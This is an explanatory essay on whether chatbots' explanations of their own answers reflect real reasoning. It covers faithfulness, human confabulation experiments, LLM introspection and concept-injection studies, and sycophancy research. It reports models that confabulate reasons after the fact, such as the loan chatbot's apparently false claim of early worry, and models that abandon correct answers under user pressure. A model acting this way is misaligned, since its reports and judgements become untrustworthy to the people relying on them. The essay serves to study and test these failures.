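# Whether chatbot explanations reflect genuine reasoning or post-hoc rationalisation

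## What it would take for an explanation to give the real reason

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can judge a case and then, on request, explain the judgement. The explanation usually reads well, but that doesn't show whether it describes what produced the judgement. Psychologists and philosophers were asking the same question about people's explanations of their own choices long before chatbots existed. The question matters most when somebody has to act on the explanation, for instance by approving a loan.

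In an invented case, a lender turns down any borrower whose chance of default is above 10%. A credit officer gives a chatbot the file on a company, and the chatbot estimates the default risk at 5% and recommends approval. The officer then tells it that a customer who accounts for 40% of the company's revenue is leaving. The chatbot now recommends refusal and says that customer concentration (dependence on a few large buyers) had been a concern from the start.

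The officer has to find out what produced the 5% risk estimate and the approval, what changed the chatbot's judgement during the conversation, and whether its remark about having been worried from the start is true. An explanation can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another. The news is a good reason to refuse and may well have caused the change, even if the remark about the earlier worry is false. Or customer concentration may have raised the first risk estimate a little, while the officer's evident alarm tipped the second answer. Because the refusal is sensible, the officer may too readily believe the chatbot's account of its earlier worry.

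### How a chatbot's text comes about

A chatbot uses a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in its context, which is all the text so far, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks a token and adds it to the context, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

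Suppose the reply so far ends with "the risk of default is about", and the model gives "5" a probability of 40%, "6" 25% and "8" 10%, with the rest spread over other continuations. Sampling means drawing the next word at random in proportion to these probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely one, so the same file can yield 5% on one run and 6% on the next. In their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that models' explanations of themselves can also vary between runs.

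If the officer asks why the answer was 5% and not 6%, the only reason may be the random draw. Facts in the file can explain why low figures were likely but may not explain the exact figure. An explanation that derives exactly 5% from the company's accounts could describe a calculation that never took place.

A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. It is part of the context when the model produces that answer, so it can influence the answer, and experimenters can test whether it does. A self-explanation is the model's account of why it answered as it did. It usually comes after the answer, and then it cannot have influenced what the model answered. Herrewijnen and colleagues use "self-explanation" for both kinds of text, as is common, but the credit officer has reason to distinguish them. The remark about early worry is a self-explanation of the 5%, and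 the model generated it from a longer context, which included bad news that was not there when it produced the 5%.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on how researchers should evaluate explanations of language software, supplies the standard vocabulary. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that actually produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that an unfaithful explanation that convinces the judge may be the worst case.

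The loan file can supply a milder version. Suppose it contains an old memo from another lender with the line "default risk: 5%", and the chatbot takes its figure from there. Asked for its reasons, the chatbot lists steady cash flow, low debt and a long trading record. All of these are in the file and support a low estimate, so a credit committee would accept the argument. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the chatbot would still have answered 5% if the cash flow had been weaker and the memo the same. A faithful explanation would have been "I copied it from the memo", even though that is a poor argument for the loan. As it is, the officer believes she has a fresh assessment of the company when she has another lender's number.

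Jacovi and Goldberg firmly advise against using people's opinions of an explanation to measure its faithfulness. Somebody able to judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would have to understand the model already, and would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility, even when the readers are experts. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that "explains" its answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and would perform better, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the software reached any answer. Likewise, a bank could find that its officers make fewer bad loans when they read the chatbot's explanations, and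 still not know whether the explanations are faithful.

An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. If the 5% was a mistake, a faithful explanation would help the officer find it.

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests that researchers were using:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
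- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Each assumption suggests a test that an explanation can fail. For example, if the parts of the input contribute separately, a tester can delete the part that the explanation treats as decisive and see whether the decision changes. If the 5% stays the same after the cash-flow figures are deleted from the loan file, that counts against the explanation that cited cash flow. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions, and they note that such tests are better at refuting than confirming. A single counter-example is enough to refute, but confirming would require checking a very large number of inputs.

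Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that the assumptions fail for large language models. The same input can yield different answers, and removing a comma can change a prediction. A model can also keep giving the same answer after a tester has deleted the relevant facts, because it relies on what it learned in training. These difficulties are real, but they seem to call for more careful testing rather than none. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if an answer stays the same after a tester removes its supposed grounds, this can count as evidence against the explanation.

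Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so none would meet a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, so that an explanation might be faithful enough to use for some tasks or some kinds of input but not for others. For the officer, an explanation could omit a hundred slight influences and still be faithful enough, as long as it named the old memo.

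### A reason for the act, and the reason behind it

Philosophers had already made a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates the reasons that favour an act from the reasons for which somebody does it, and illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. One reason in favour of the tax is that it will reduce child obesity, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motive doesn't weaken the obesity argument, and she could give that argument in every interview, but it isn't why she acted.

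A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that to act for a reason, she must act because she has it, and he took this "because" to be causal. When he published the argument in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, names Davidson as the main person responsible for reversing that consensus. His account still has critics. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, holds that it has caused confusion and offers a different account of how actions are explained, which also gives the agent's own reasons a proper place. Both sides accept that having a reason differs from acting for it, but they disagree about how to understand the "because".

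For Davidson, a reason was an attitude such as a desire, together with a belief that the act would serve it. People disagree about whether language models have desires or beliefs, but we can assess the loan case using only his claim that reasons cause actions. On that reading, the remark about early worry means that something in the file about customers raised the first estimate, or made approval less likely than it would otherwise have been. If the file listed the company's customers, the remark could be true even though the model approved the loan at 5%, because other considerations can outweigh a small worry. If removing the list made no difference to the answers, the remark would be false, even if it sounds prudent. If the file contained nothing about customers, it is hard to see what the worry could have been about.

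An explanation can be accurate even if it is given after the decision. A human loan officer who refuses an application in the morning and writes up her reasons in the afternoon may report them exactly. "Post-hoc rationalisation" is the term for an explanation composed to fit an answer already settled, citing reasons that did not produce it. Any reader can see that an explanation came after the answer, but it takes evidence to show whether the stated reasons produced the answer. A related term, confabulation, refers to a false account of one's own reasons given without intending to deceive. Most of what psychologists know about it comes from experiments on ordinary, honest people.

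### People explaining their own choices

In the best-known of these experiments, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

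Nisbett and Wilson found the effect somewhat by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence choices with smell. They did not know why position mattered, but guessed that shoppers might hold off from choosing the first things they see. People do not always favour items on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists later experiments with pens, chairs, chewing gum and many other items in which people favoured the middle. But the shoppers' explanations fail whichever position people favour, because the stockings were identical and differences in knit or sheerness could not have decided their choices.

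Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people arrive at such explanations by drawing on shared ideas about what usually causes what and picking a cause that seems to fit, rather than by watching themselves decide. They supported this with an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Female participants read a long application file from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts, including her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how far each fact had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence a person's ratings.

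| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of participants' own reports with the real influences |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports matched the real influences perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not track them at all. Participants were therefore nearly right about what influenced their ratings of intelligence. But the observers were just as accurate on intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98, and about as inaccurate as the participants on the other ratings.

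People can correctly explain their reasons from general knowledge, without any special view of their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness of one's own mental processes only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. When the chatbot attributes its refusal to the loss of a customer worth 40% of revenue, it gives the reason any banker would have guessed. The explanation may well be true, but the officer can infer little from that about whether the chatbot can report on its own workings.

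Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits to their evidence. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Position may have been only one of several causes, in which case a shopper who named another cause was not wholly wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. The studies also could not show that people are never accurate about how they decide. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, objects to the sceptical conclusion that many readers have drawn from the stocking study. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and mistake reasoning or looking back for introspection. This argument may defend introspection as philosophers understand it, but it is less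 useful to the credit officer, who wants to know the causes.

Shoppers' tendency to choose items on the right shows that many of their explanations were wrong, but not which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual cases. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and at most 26% when later reports of noticing are included. Swaps between quite different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones.

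Most people explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Independent raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those and the ordinary ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Hall, Johansson and colleagues thought nobody was pursuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) they present their method, which they call choice blindness, as a way to continue it.

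Yet some of the explanations participants gave after a swap were true. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, explained the choice by saying that she smiled. The woman in the photograph originally chosen had been smiling. The participant gave the true reason despite the delay and the switch, and worded it in the same way as the false explanations.

### From people to machines

The human results justify some wariness about chatbots. Confidence and detail did not distinguish true explanations from false ones, even in people who had every reason to be honest, so there is no good case for trusting those signs in a machine's text. A false explanation also doesn't have to be a lie. Nisbett and Wilson's idea of a shared stock of plausible causes has a clear counterpart in language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many explanations of why banks refuse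 loans. A model could produce a suitable explanation with no record of what had influenced its own answer.

The comparison with people shows only what could be true of chatbots. The 13% and 26% figures come from people looking at faces for a few seconds, and they don't predict any chatbot's error rate. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the mechanism even in people, so their results can hardly establish that a language model shares it. Nor do they establish that a model is unable to report its reasons. Establishing either would take experiments on models, and researchers have run some, including experiments that swap the model's choices.

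A chatbot is easier to test than a person in one respect, because it can be rerun with no memory of its first answer. Nobody can make a shopper forget the first visit and choose again with the stockings in a new order, but the credit officer can open a fresh conversation, paste in the same file without the list of customers, and see what risk figure comes out. Changing one fact in the input to see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies is called a counterfactual edit. One rerun settles very little, because sampling makes the answers vary. She would need to compare a batch of answers with the list and a batch without it. If the two batches looked the same, she would have good reason to disbelieve the remark about having been worried from the start.

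## What a chatbot can report about an answer it has already given

The credit officer may find it easier to ask "why did you say 5%?" in the same conversation than to open a new one. The chatbot will reply in the first person, as though it remembered. Whether the reply can be better than a guess depends partly on how much of the earlier computation is still available when she asks.

The chat software adds her question to the context after the refusal, and the model generates its explanation from the whole text. Developers who manage conversations themselves do this by hand. OpenAI's *Conversation state* tells them to include the model's previous output in the next request, so the model receives its earlier answer as text in a transcript.

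It goes too far to conclude, as many do, that the chatbot has no access at all to its earlier processing and is no better placed to explain the 5% than a stranger reading the transcript.

### Traces of the earlier computation

Most language models process text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Attention heads within the layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones but never backwards, so a question at the end of a conversation doesn't change the activations for the text before it. If the same model processes the same text again, it computes the same activations, apart from rounding differences. Providers can also store intermediate results and reuse them to save money and time.

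So the model can base its explanation of the 5% on information that a stranger reading the transcript doesn't have. Just before the "5", the activations contained whatever made 5 more likely than 6, and attention heads can still draw on much of it while the model writes its explanation.

There are limits to this. At each layer, a later token can draw only on what the layers below have computed for earlier tokens. Anything computed near the top layer therefore becomes available only near the top, where few layers remain to turn it into an explanation. The random draw between 5 and 6 happened after the model had computed the probabilities, and its only trace is the "5" itself. If the officer has since switched to a different model, the new model has the same text but computes its own activations for it.

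An experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows that a model can make some use of these traces. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation as though the company's model Claude Opus 4.1 had said it. When asked about it next, the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added a pattern of activations representing "bread" before the inserted reply. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from activations that preceded the reply.

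That refutes the claim of no access at all. It gives the officer little reassurance, though, because the model reported as its own an intention that the experimenter had planted. The test also covered only whether a word was the model's own. A fairly crude check of whether the word fitted the preceding activations could produce the same result, without explaining why a company's default risk came out at 5%.

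### Whether hidden reasoning is still there

Many chatbots now write a chain of thought before they reply, though users usually see little or none of it. If the model worked out the 5% there, that text would be the obvious place to look for its reasons. Depending on the model and the settings, the text may or may not still be in the context when the officer asks her question, and the defaults have changed over time.

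OpenAI and Anthropic both used to discard a model's reasoning after each turn. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* described this in its guidance for developers on o3 and o4-mini, and an older version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described the same arrangement for Claude. A model asked about its previous answer therefore had the answer in its context but not the reasoning that led to it.

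According to OpenAI's current documentation, earlier reasoning is still left out by default for models released before GPT-5.6, but the GPT-5.6 models keep whatever is available. Developers can change this setting on models that support it. Reasoning does not carry over between model families, so a conversation that moves from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 loses it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer's software receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and sends it back with later messages, and the server decrypts it to rebuild the model's context.

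A chatbot does not always keep its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some developers who edit earlier parts of a conversation can choose to have the affected reasoning removed, and the model then replies without it. On some models, the system also drops reasoning that came from an unconnected account. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that moves to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps other models' reasoning, but one that moves from Fable 5.2 to another model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, loses Fable's reasoning. In a long conversation, software may also replace older turns with a summary, so even the original file and the first reply may no longer be there in full.

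The officer can't inspect any of this. OpenAI's interface for developers does not return the reasoning text, and Anthropic's returns at most a summary written by a different model. The reply to "why did you say 5%?" may therefore draw on a written record in one product and have no such record to draw on in another, and the two replies could read exactly alike. Even a complete record would show only what the model wrote before answering, and it would take a separate test to find out whether that writing produced the answer.

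### A secret choice that nobody made

An experimenter can set up a conversation in which the thing the model reports cannot have happened. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, did this with a guessing game. He used Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Each saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly, keep it hidden and respond only with "DONE". The experimenter's software supplied the "DONE", later asked which option the model had chosen, and measured the probability the model gave to each of the ten answers.

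Every run reached that question with the same preceding text, so the model was in the same state each time. Its answers were still spread over the ten options. Sampling produced those differences while the model was answering, so the model can't have secretly settled on a number beforehand.

For comparison, Shkolnikov put a real choice into the context with the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then assigned about 99.9% probability to option 8. Each option also had a two-digit value, and when asked for that value instead of the option's number, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. The models could therefore report a secret choice when the context contained one.

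In a further version, Shkolnikov let sampling pick an option and then added the result to the conversation. The models then favoured that option in about 99% of cases. He also asked them to explain the choice in a sentence beginning "I chose index N because". The explanations matched whichever option had entered the conversation. When the context had also supplied a reason for the choice (that the option was even-numbered), the models repeated that reason.

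Earlier researchers had taken changing answers in this kind of game as a sign that a model's hidden belief was drifting. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the model had only been told to choose, and almost none when the context contained a choice. He uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later explanation of it, as evidence that the choice or the reason already existed.

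In the loan conversation, the 5% is like the option that sampling picked and Shkolnikov added to the text. It is in the transcript, so the chatbot should have no trouble reporting it and can readily supply reasons for it. The worry about customer concentration is more like the secret choice. The chatbot didn't mention it before the bad news, and its later claim that the worry was there from the start doesn't show that it was.

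But the comparison is limited, because the ten options were arbitrary. There was no good reason to prefer one to another, so the models had no real reasons to report. A loan file contains many possible reasons for an answer. If it lists the company's customers, the model may have represented the company's dependence on one of them every time it processed the file, and that could have affected the 5% without appearing in the reply. The experiment shows that a model can explain a choice without having had the reason beforehand, but not that this happened in the officer's case.

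The work is also a preprint by a single independent researcher, who tested two models. The scripted "DONE" left no room for hidden reasoning. If a chatbot writes "I'll take 8" in its chain of thought and that text stays in its context, it has made a secret choice that it can look up later. The result of the game could be quite different on the models that now keep earlier reasoning.

### Reports that an outsider could not have guessed

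Nisbett and Wilson required people's reports to be more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers apply a similar standard, called "privileged access", to language models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) defines the term so that a report shows privileged access only if it depends on the model's internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain.

Some tests that seemed to show introspection do not meet this standard. In one, researchers sorted short descriptions of actions into two groups according to a model's activations and gave the model some labelled examples. The model then predicted the labels of other descriptions well. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well or better on one version of the task. On another version, they scrambled the labels used for the sorting, so that the groups still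 corresponded to something in the activations but no longer to anything in the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found better evidence of privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict their own behaviour, and a model predicted itself better than a second model that had the same information about it. Binder's team acknowledged a simpler explanation than self-inspection, which is that the model may simulate its own response to the question and report the outcome. The access is still privileged, because an outsider can't simulate that response as well, but being able to predict an answer doesn't mean knowing the reasons for it.

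Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to the officer's question by asking models how much weight they had given to different considerations. They first trained the models to make choices using randomly generated weights, so that the models couldn't guess the weights from common sense. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' actual choices at about 0.5, which is far from accurate but unlikely to be chance. The simpler explanation is that training may have stored a fact about the model, such as that it gives price a lot of weight, which the model can repeat without observing any decision.

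A follow-up shows how much a model's accuracy in making decisions can differ from its accuracy in reporting how it makes them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as price and noise. The training consisted only of choices. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, to state the weights as numbers, and compared versions saved at two stages of training.

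| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of its choices with the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of its reported weights with those behind its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The two versions made similar choices, but only the later one could describe what it was doing, even though nobody had trained it to. Atkinson and colleagues found that the later version depended on changes in earlier layers of the network, and that they could improve a smaller model's reports by training only roughly the first quarter to half of its layers. They hypothesise that the preferences must be stored early enough for the parts of the model that produce words to use them, which fits with the limit on what later tokens can draw on.

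They also looked for a way to tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones without checking the content of the reports. In 32 matched pairs of models, the accurate reporters used more of the same internal components for deciding and for reporting. They averaged 0.34 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.08 for the inaccurate reporters. This is evidence that the reports and the choices had a common cause, which correlation alone could not establish. But the two groups' scores overlapped, and a low score did not rule out an accurate report. A model might even confabulate a correct description of its weights through a process unrelated to how it made its choices.

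In this follow-up, the models described their general preferences in a conversation that contained no earlier decision. Good performance on that task might support a chatbot's statement that it generally weighs customer concentration heavily. But a general habit is weak evidence for a claim about a particular occasion, such as "I was worried about it when I said 5%."

### Planting a state and asking about it

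To test a model's report about a particular occasion, a researcher has to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Lindsey did this by inserting a known concept himself, a method called concept injection. He recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produced, subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

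At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then correctly identified the concept, about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also used unrelated questions to check whether injections simply made the model more inclined to say yes, and found no such effect. Still, he describes the ability as highly unreliable. He could not verify the further details the model gave about what the injected thought felt like, and these may have been confabulated, so a single reply could contain both a true report and invented details.

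Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests privileged access, because the text does not reveal the injection. But they object that the model may be detecting only that something is unusual, since an altered state and an unusual state always occurred together in Lindsey's trials. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to the activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude Opus 4.1, because its activations are not accessible outside Anthropic.

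They want evidence of something more demanding, which they call second-order computation. The model would have to represent facts about its own states, not just react to them. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. It would often be right without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. This matters a great deal for the philosophy of introspection but probably less for the officer, because she could use a reliable alarm however it worked. An alarm that registers only oddness would be little help to her, however, since the computation behind the 5% may not have been odd.

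In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text, or nowhere, and required the model to name the place or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so that the model could not pick up clues from its own reply. Guessing among the ten places would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Named the right place after an injection | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
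|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the places, and the results varied surprisingly with the labels. With digits in shuffled order, the LLaMA model reported an injection in about 87% of the runs that had none. The overall result is still well above chance, and Zou and colleagues traced it to particular attention heads. One small group influences whether the model reports any change, and another group of one or two heads helps select the place. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the reports largely stopped even though the second group was still supplying the location, so a model can contain the right information and fail to report it.

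Zou and colleagues reject the distinction between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count a report as introspective access if it depends on the internal change by an internal route and involves more than outputting the injected concept. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Either way, the models located a disturbance, and their one-word answers did not explain a judgement.

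Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a much less encouraging result. He altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. He also asked this in sham runs, where he had altered nothing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, the models scored 0.5007. Yet the information was present in the activations of the two models where he tested for it, since a simple classifier trained on them could tell the altered runs from the sham runs with 96% and 75% accuracy. A model specially trained to make such reports was almost perfect.

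The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Zou and colleagues tuned the strength and position of their injections for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that the model had done best on in preliminary trials, while Ferrara tried a wider range of alterations. Ferrara's models were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters. Lindsey found the strongest results in the most capable models he tested, so the chatbot on the officer's desk may do better than Ferrara's.

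Ferrara included a version that resembles the officer's situation more closely than most of this research does. The model first completed its task. Then, with the question and its own answer in front of it, it had to say whether its computation had been altered. It did no better than when Ferrara asked straight away. Even a success would have been modest, because the model only had to answer yes or no, while the officer is asking for a reason.

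## Telling a reversal caused by evidence from one caused by pressure

To work out why the chatbot turned against the loan, the officer can look at what she told it between the two answers as well as at its own explanation. The news about the customer is evidence about the company, but any alarm in her message mostly shows how worried she is. To judge whether the news or the alarm changed the answer, she first needs to know how much the news alone should have raised the risk.

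### How far the news should raise the risk

Suppose companies that go on to default are four times as likely to have lost a customer this large as companies that don't, say 40% compared with 10%. Among 1,000 borrowers with a 5% risk of default, 50 will default and 950 won't. Of these, 20 defaulters and 95 others will have lost such a customer. So 20 of the 115 companies that lost one, or about 17%, will default.

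This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence. The rule is simplest with odds, and a 5% risk means odds of 1 to 19. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among defaulters as among other borrowers. With a ratio of four, the odds become 4 to 19, which is again about 17%.

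The lender's limit is 10%, so the chatbot ought to reverse its recommendation. Any likelihood ratio above about 2.1 would have justified the reversal. With a ratio of 1.5, the risk would rise only to about 7%, and the chatbot should raise its estimate but still recommend the loan. If it overreacted and put the new risk at 40%, it would still be right to recommend refusal, but that estimate would make sense only if the news were nearly 13 times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay.

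The ratio of four is invented, and a real lender would have to estimate it from its own records. The calculation also assumes that the first estimate did not already account for the customer's departure. If the file mentioned that the customer had given notice, the officer was repeating old evidence, and her message should have barely changed the estimate.

Now suppose she had said only that 5% looked far too low. This would be an unsupported challenge, a disagreement with no new evidence about the case. If she is as likely to say it about a sound company as about a failing one, the likelihood ratio is one and the risk should stay at 5%. If she were an experienced officer whose doubts had often proved right, her disagreement would be evidence even without reasons. But the chatbot seldom knows her record, so it has little basis for changing its estimate much.

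### Sticking to an answer and overreacting to advice

Experimenters can remove this uncertainty by telling a model how reliable the challenger is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another language model, which was right a stated percentage of the time, had also answered. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with the model, contradict it or give no visible answer. In half the conditions the model could see its own first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

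They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. They could then compare each change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule required. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%, and it should keep its answer.

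Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden, but only 39.2% of the time if it was visible. When its first answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer, Gemma never changed its answer. Seeing its first answer also made it overconfident, by about 21 percentage points when there was no advice.

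Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example above, that would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to the other answer. Advice that agreed with it changed its confidence by almost exactly the right amount. Even when the researchers described the disagreeing adviser as right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

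In an ordinary conversation, the chatbot's earlier answer is visible to it, so both errors can occur at once and partly cancel. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's final confidence was on average about 9 points too high if its earlier answer was visible and 30 points too low if it was hidden. The loan chatbot could therefore arrive at a risk of 17% by sticking too closely to its first estimate while also overreacting to the officer, and the figure would look the same as if it had weighed the officer's input correctly.

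To test whether the source of the answer mattered, Kumaran's team next told Gemma that the visible first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma now changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so it no longer tended to stick with an answer because it could see it. In a separate test, they asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model corrected the false answer 74.5% of the time, which shows that it was not just copying whatever answer it saw.

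Kumaran and colleagues attribute the models' tendency to stick to visible answers to a drive for self-consistency, although that describes the behaviour more than it explains it. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also showed this tendency. The researchers could not check o1-preview for overreaction because OpenAI does not release its probabilities. These are old models answering trivia questions, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to a current chatbot assessing a loan.

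### Disagreement from a user

Sycophancy is giving way to a user's view or preference at the expense of accuracy. In the early experiments, researchers let a model answer and then asked "Are you sure?" or disagreed without giving a reason. Kim and Khashabi (2025) recount in *Challenging the Evaluator* that these challenges lowered the models' accuracy, and that the models often apologised as they changed their answers. Researchers traced part of the problem to training on human ratings, because raters tended to reward agreement. Those models are now several generations old, so the early results are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot gives way. The experiments also did not show whether the models were bad at weighing arguments or gave way because the arguments came from a user.

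Kim and Khashabi separated the effect of evidence from that of pressure by presenting the same argument in two ways. They collected multiple-choice questions on which language models disagreed, balanced so that a model's first answer was right about half the time. In one version, a user replied with another model's full argument for a different answer. In the other, the model saw its original answer and the opposing one side by side and chose the more accurate one.

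Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came from a user in conversation than when the two answers were presented side by side. GPT-4.1 abandoned a correct answer 23.5% of the time in conversation and 13.4% side by side. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so 80.3% and 43.4% of the time. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which was more easily swayed side by side. The argument was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how the researchers presented it.

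The wording of a challenge had an even larger effect. When a user wrote only "The answer should be C", the models adopted C 84.5% of the time on average. They adopted it 56.1% of the time when given a complete argument for C in more formal language, and 24.1% of the time when formally asked to consider the answer without an argument. The formal requests also told the models to take their earlier analysis into account, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, a short assertion contains less evidence than a full argument, so it should not have had more influence.

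Being told that an expert disagrees could also pressure a model to change its answer. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt containing the evidence. They then continued from each answer in three separate ways, asking the model to reconsider, telling it that another assistant disagreed, or telling it that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. The disagreeing assistant gave no reasons.

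GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the dissenter was anonymous and 16.9% when the dissenter was labelled an expert. To isolate the label's effect, Tang and Lin ran a version in which both dissenters gave the same two-sentence argument. Three models then changed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often when the dissenter was the expert. Among four newer models, the average difference was 2.0 points.

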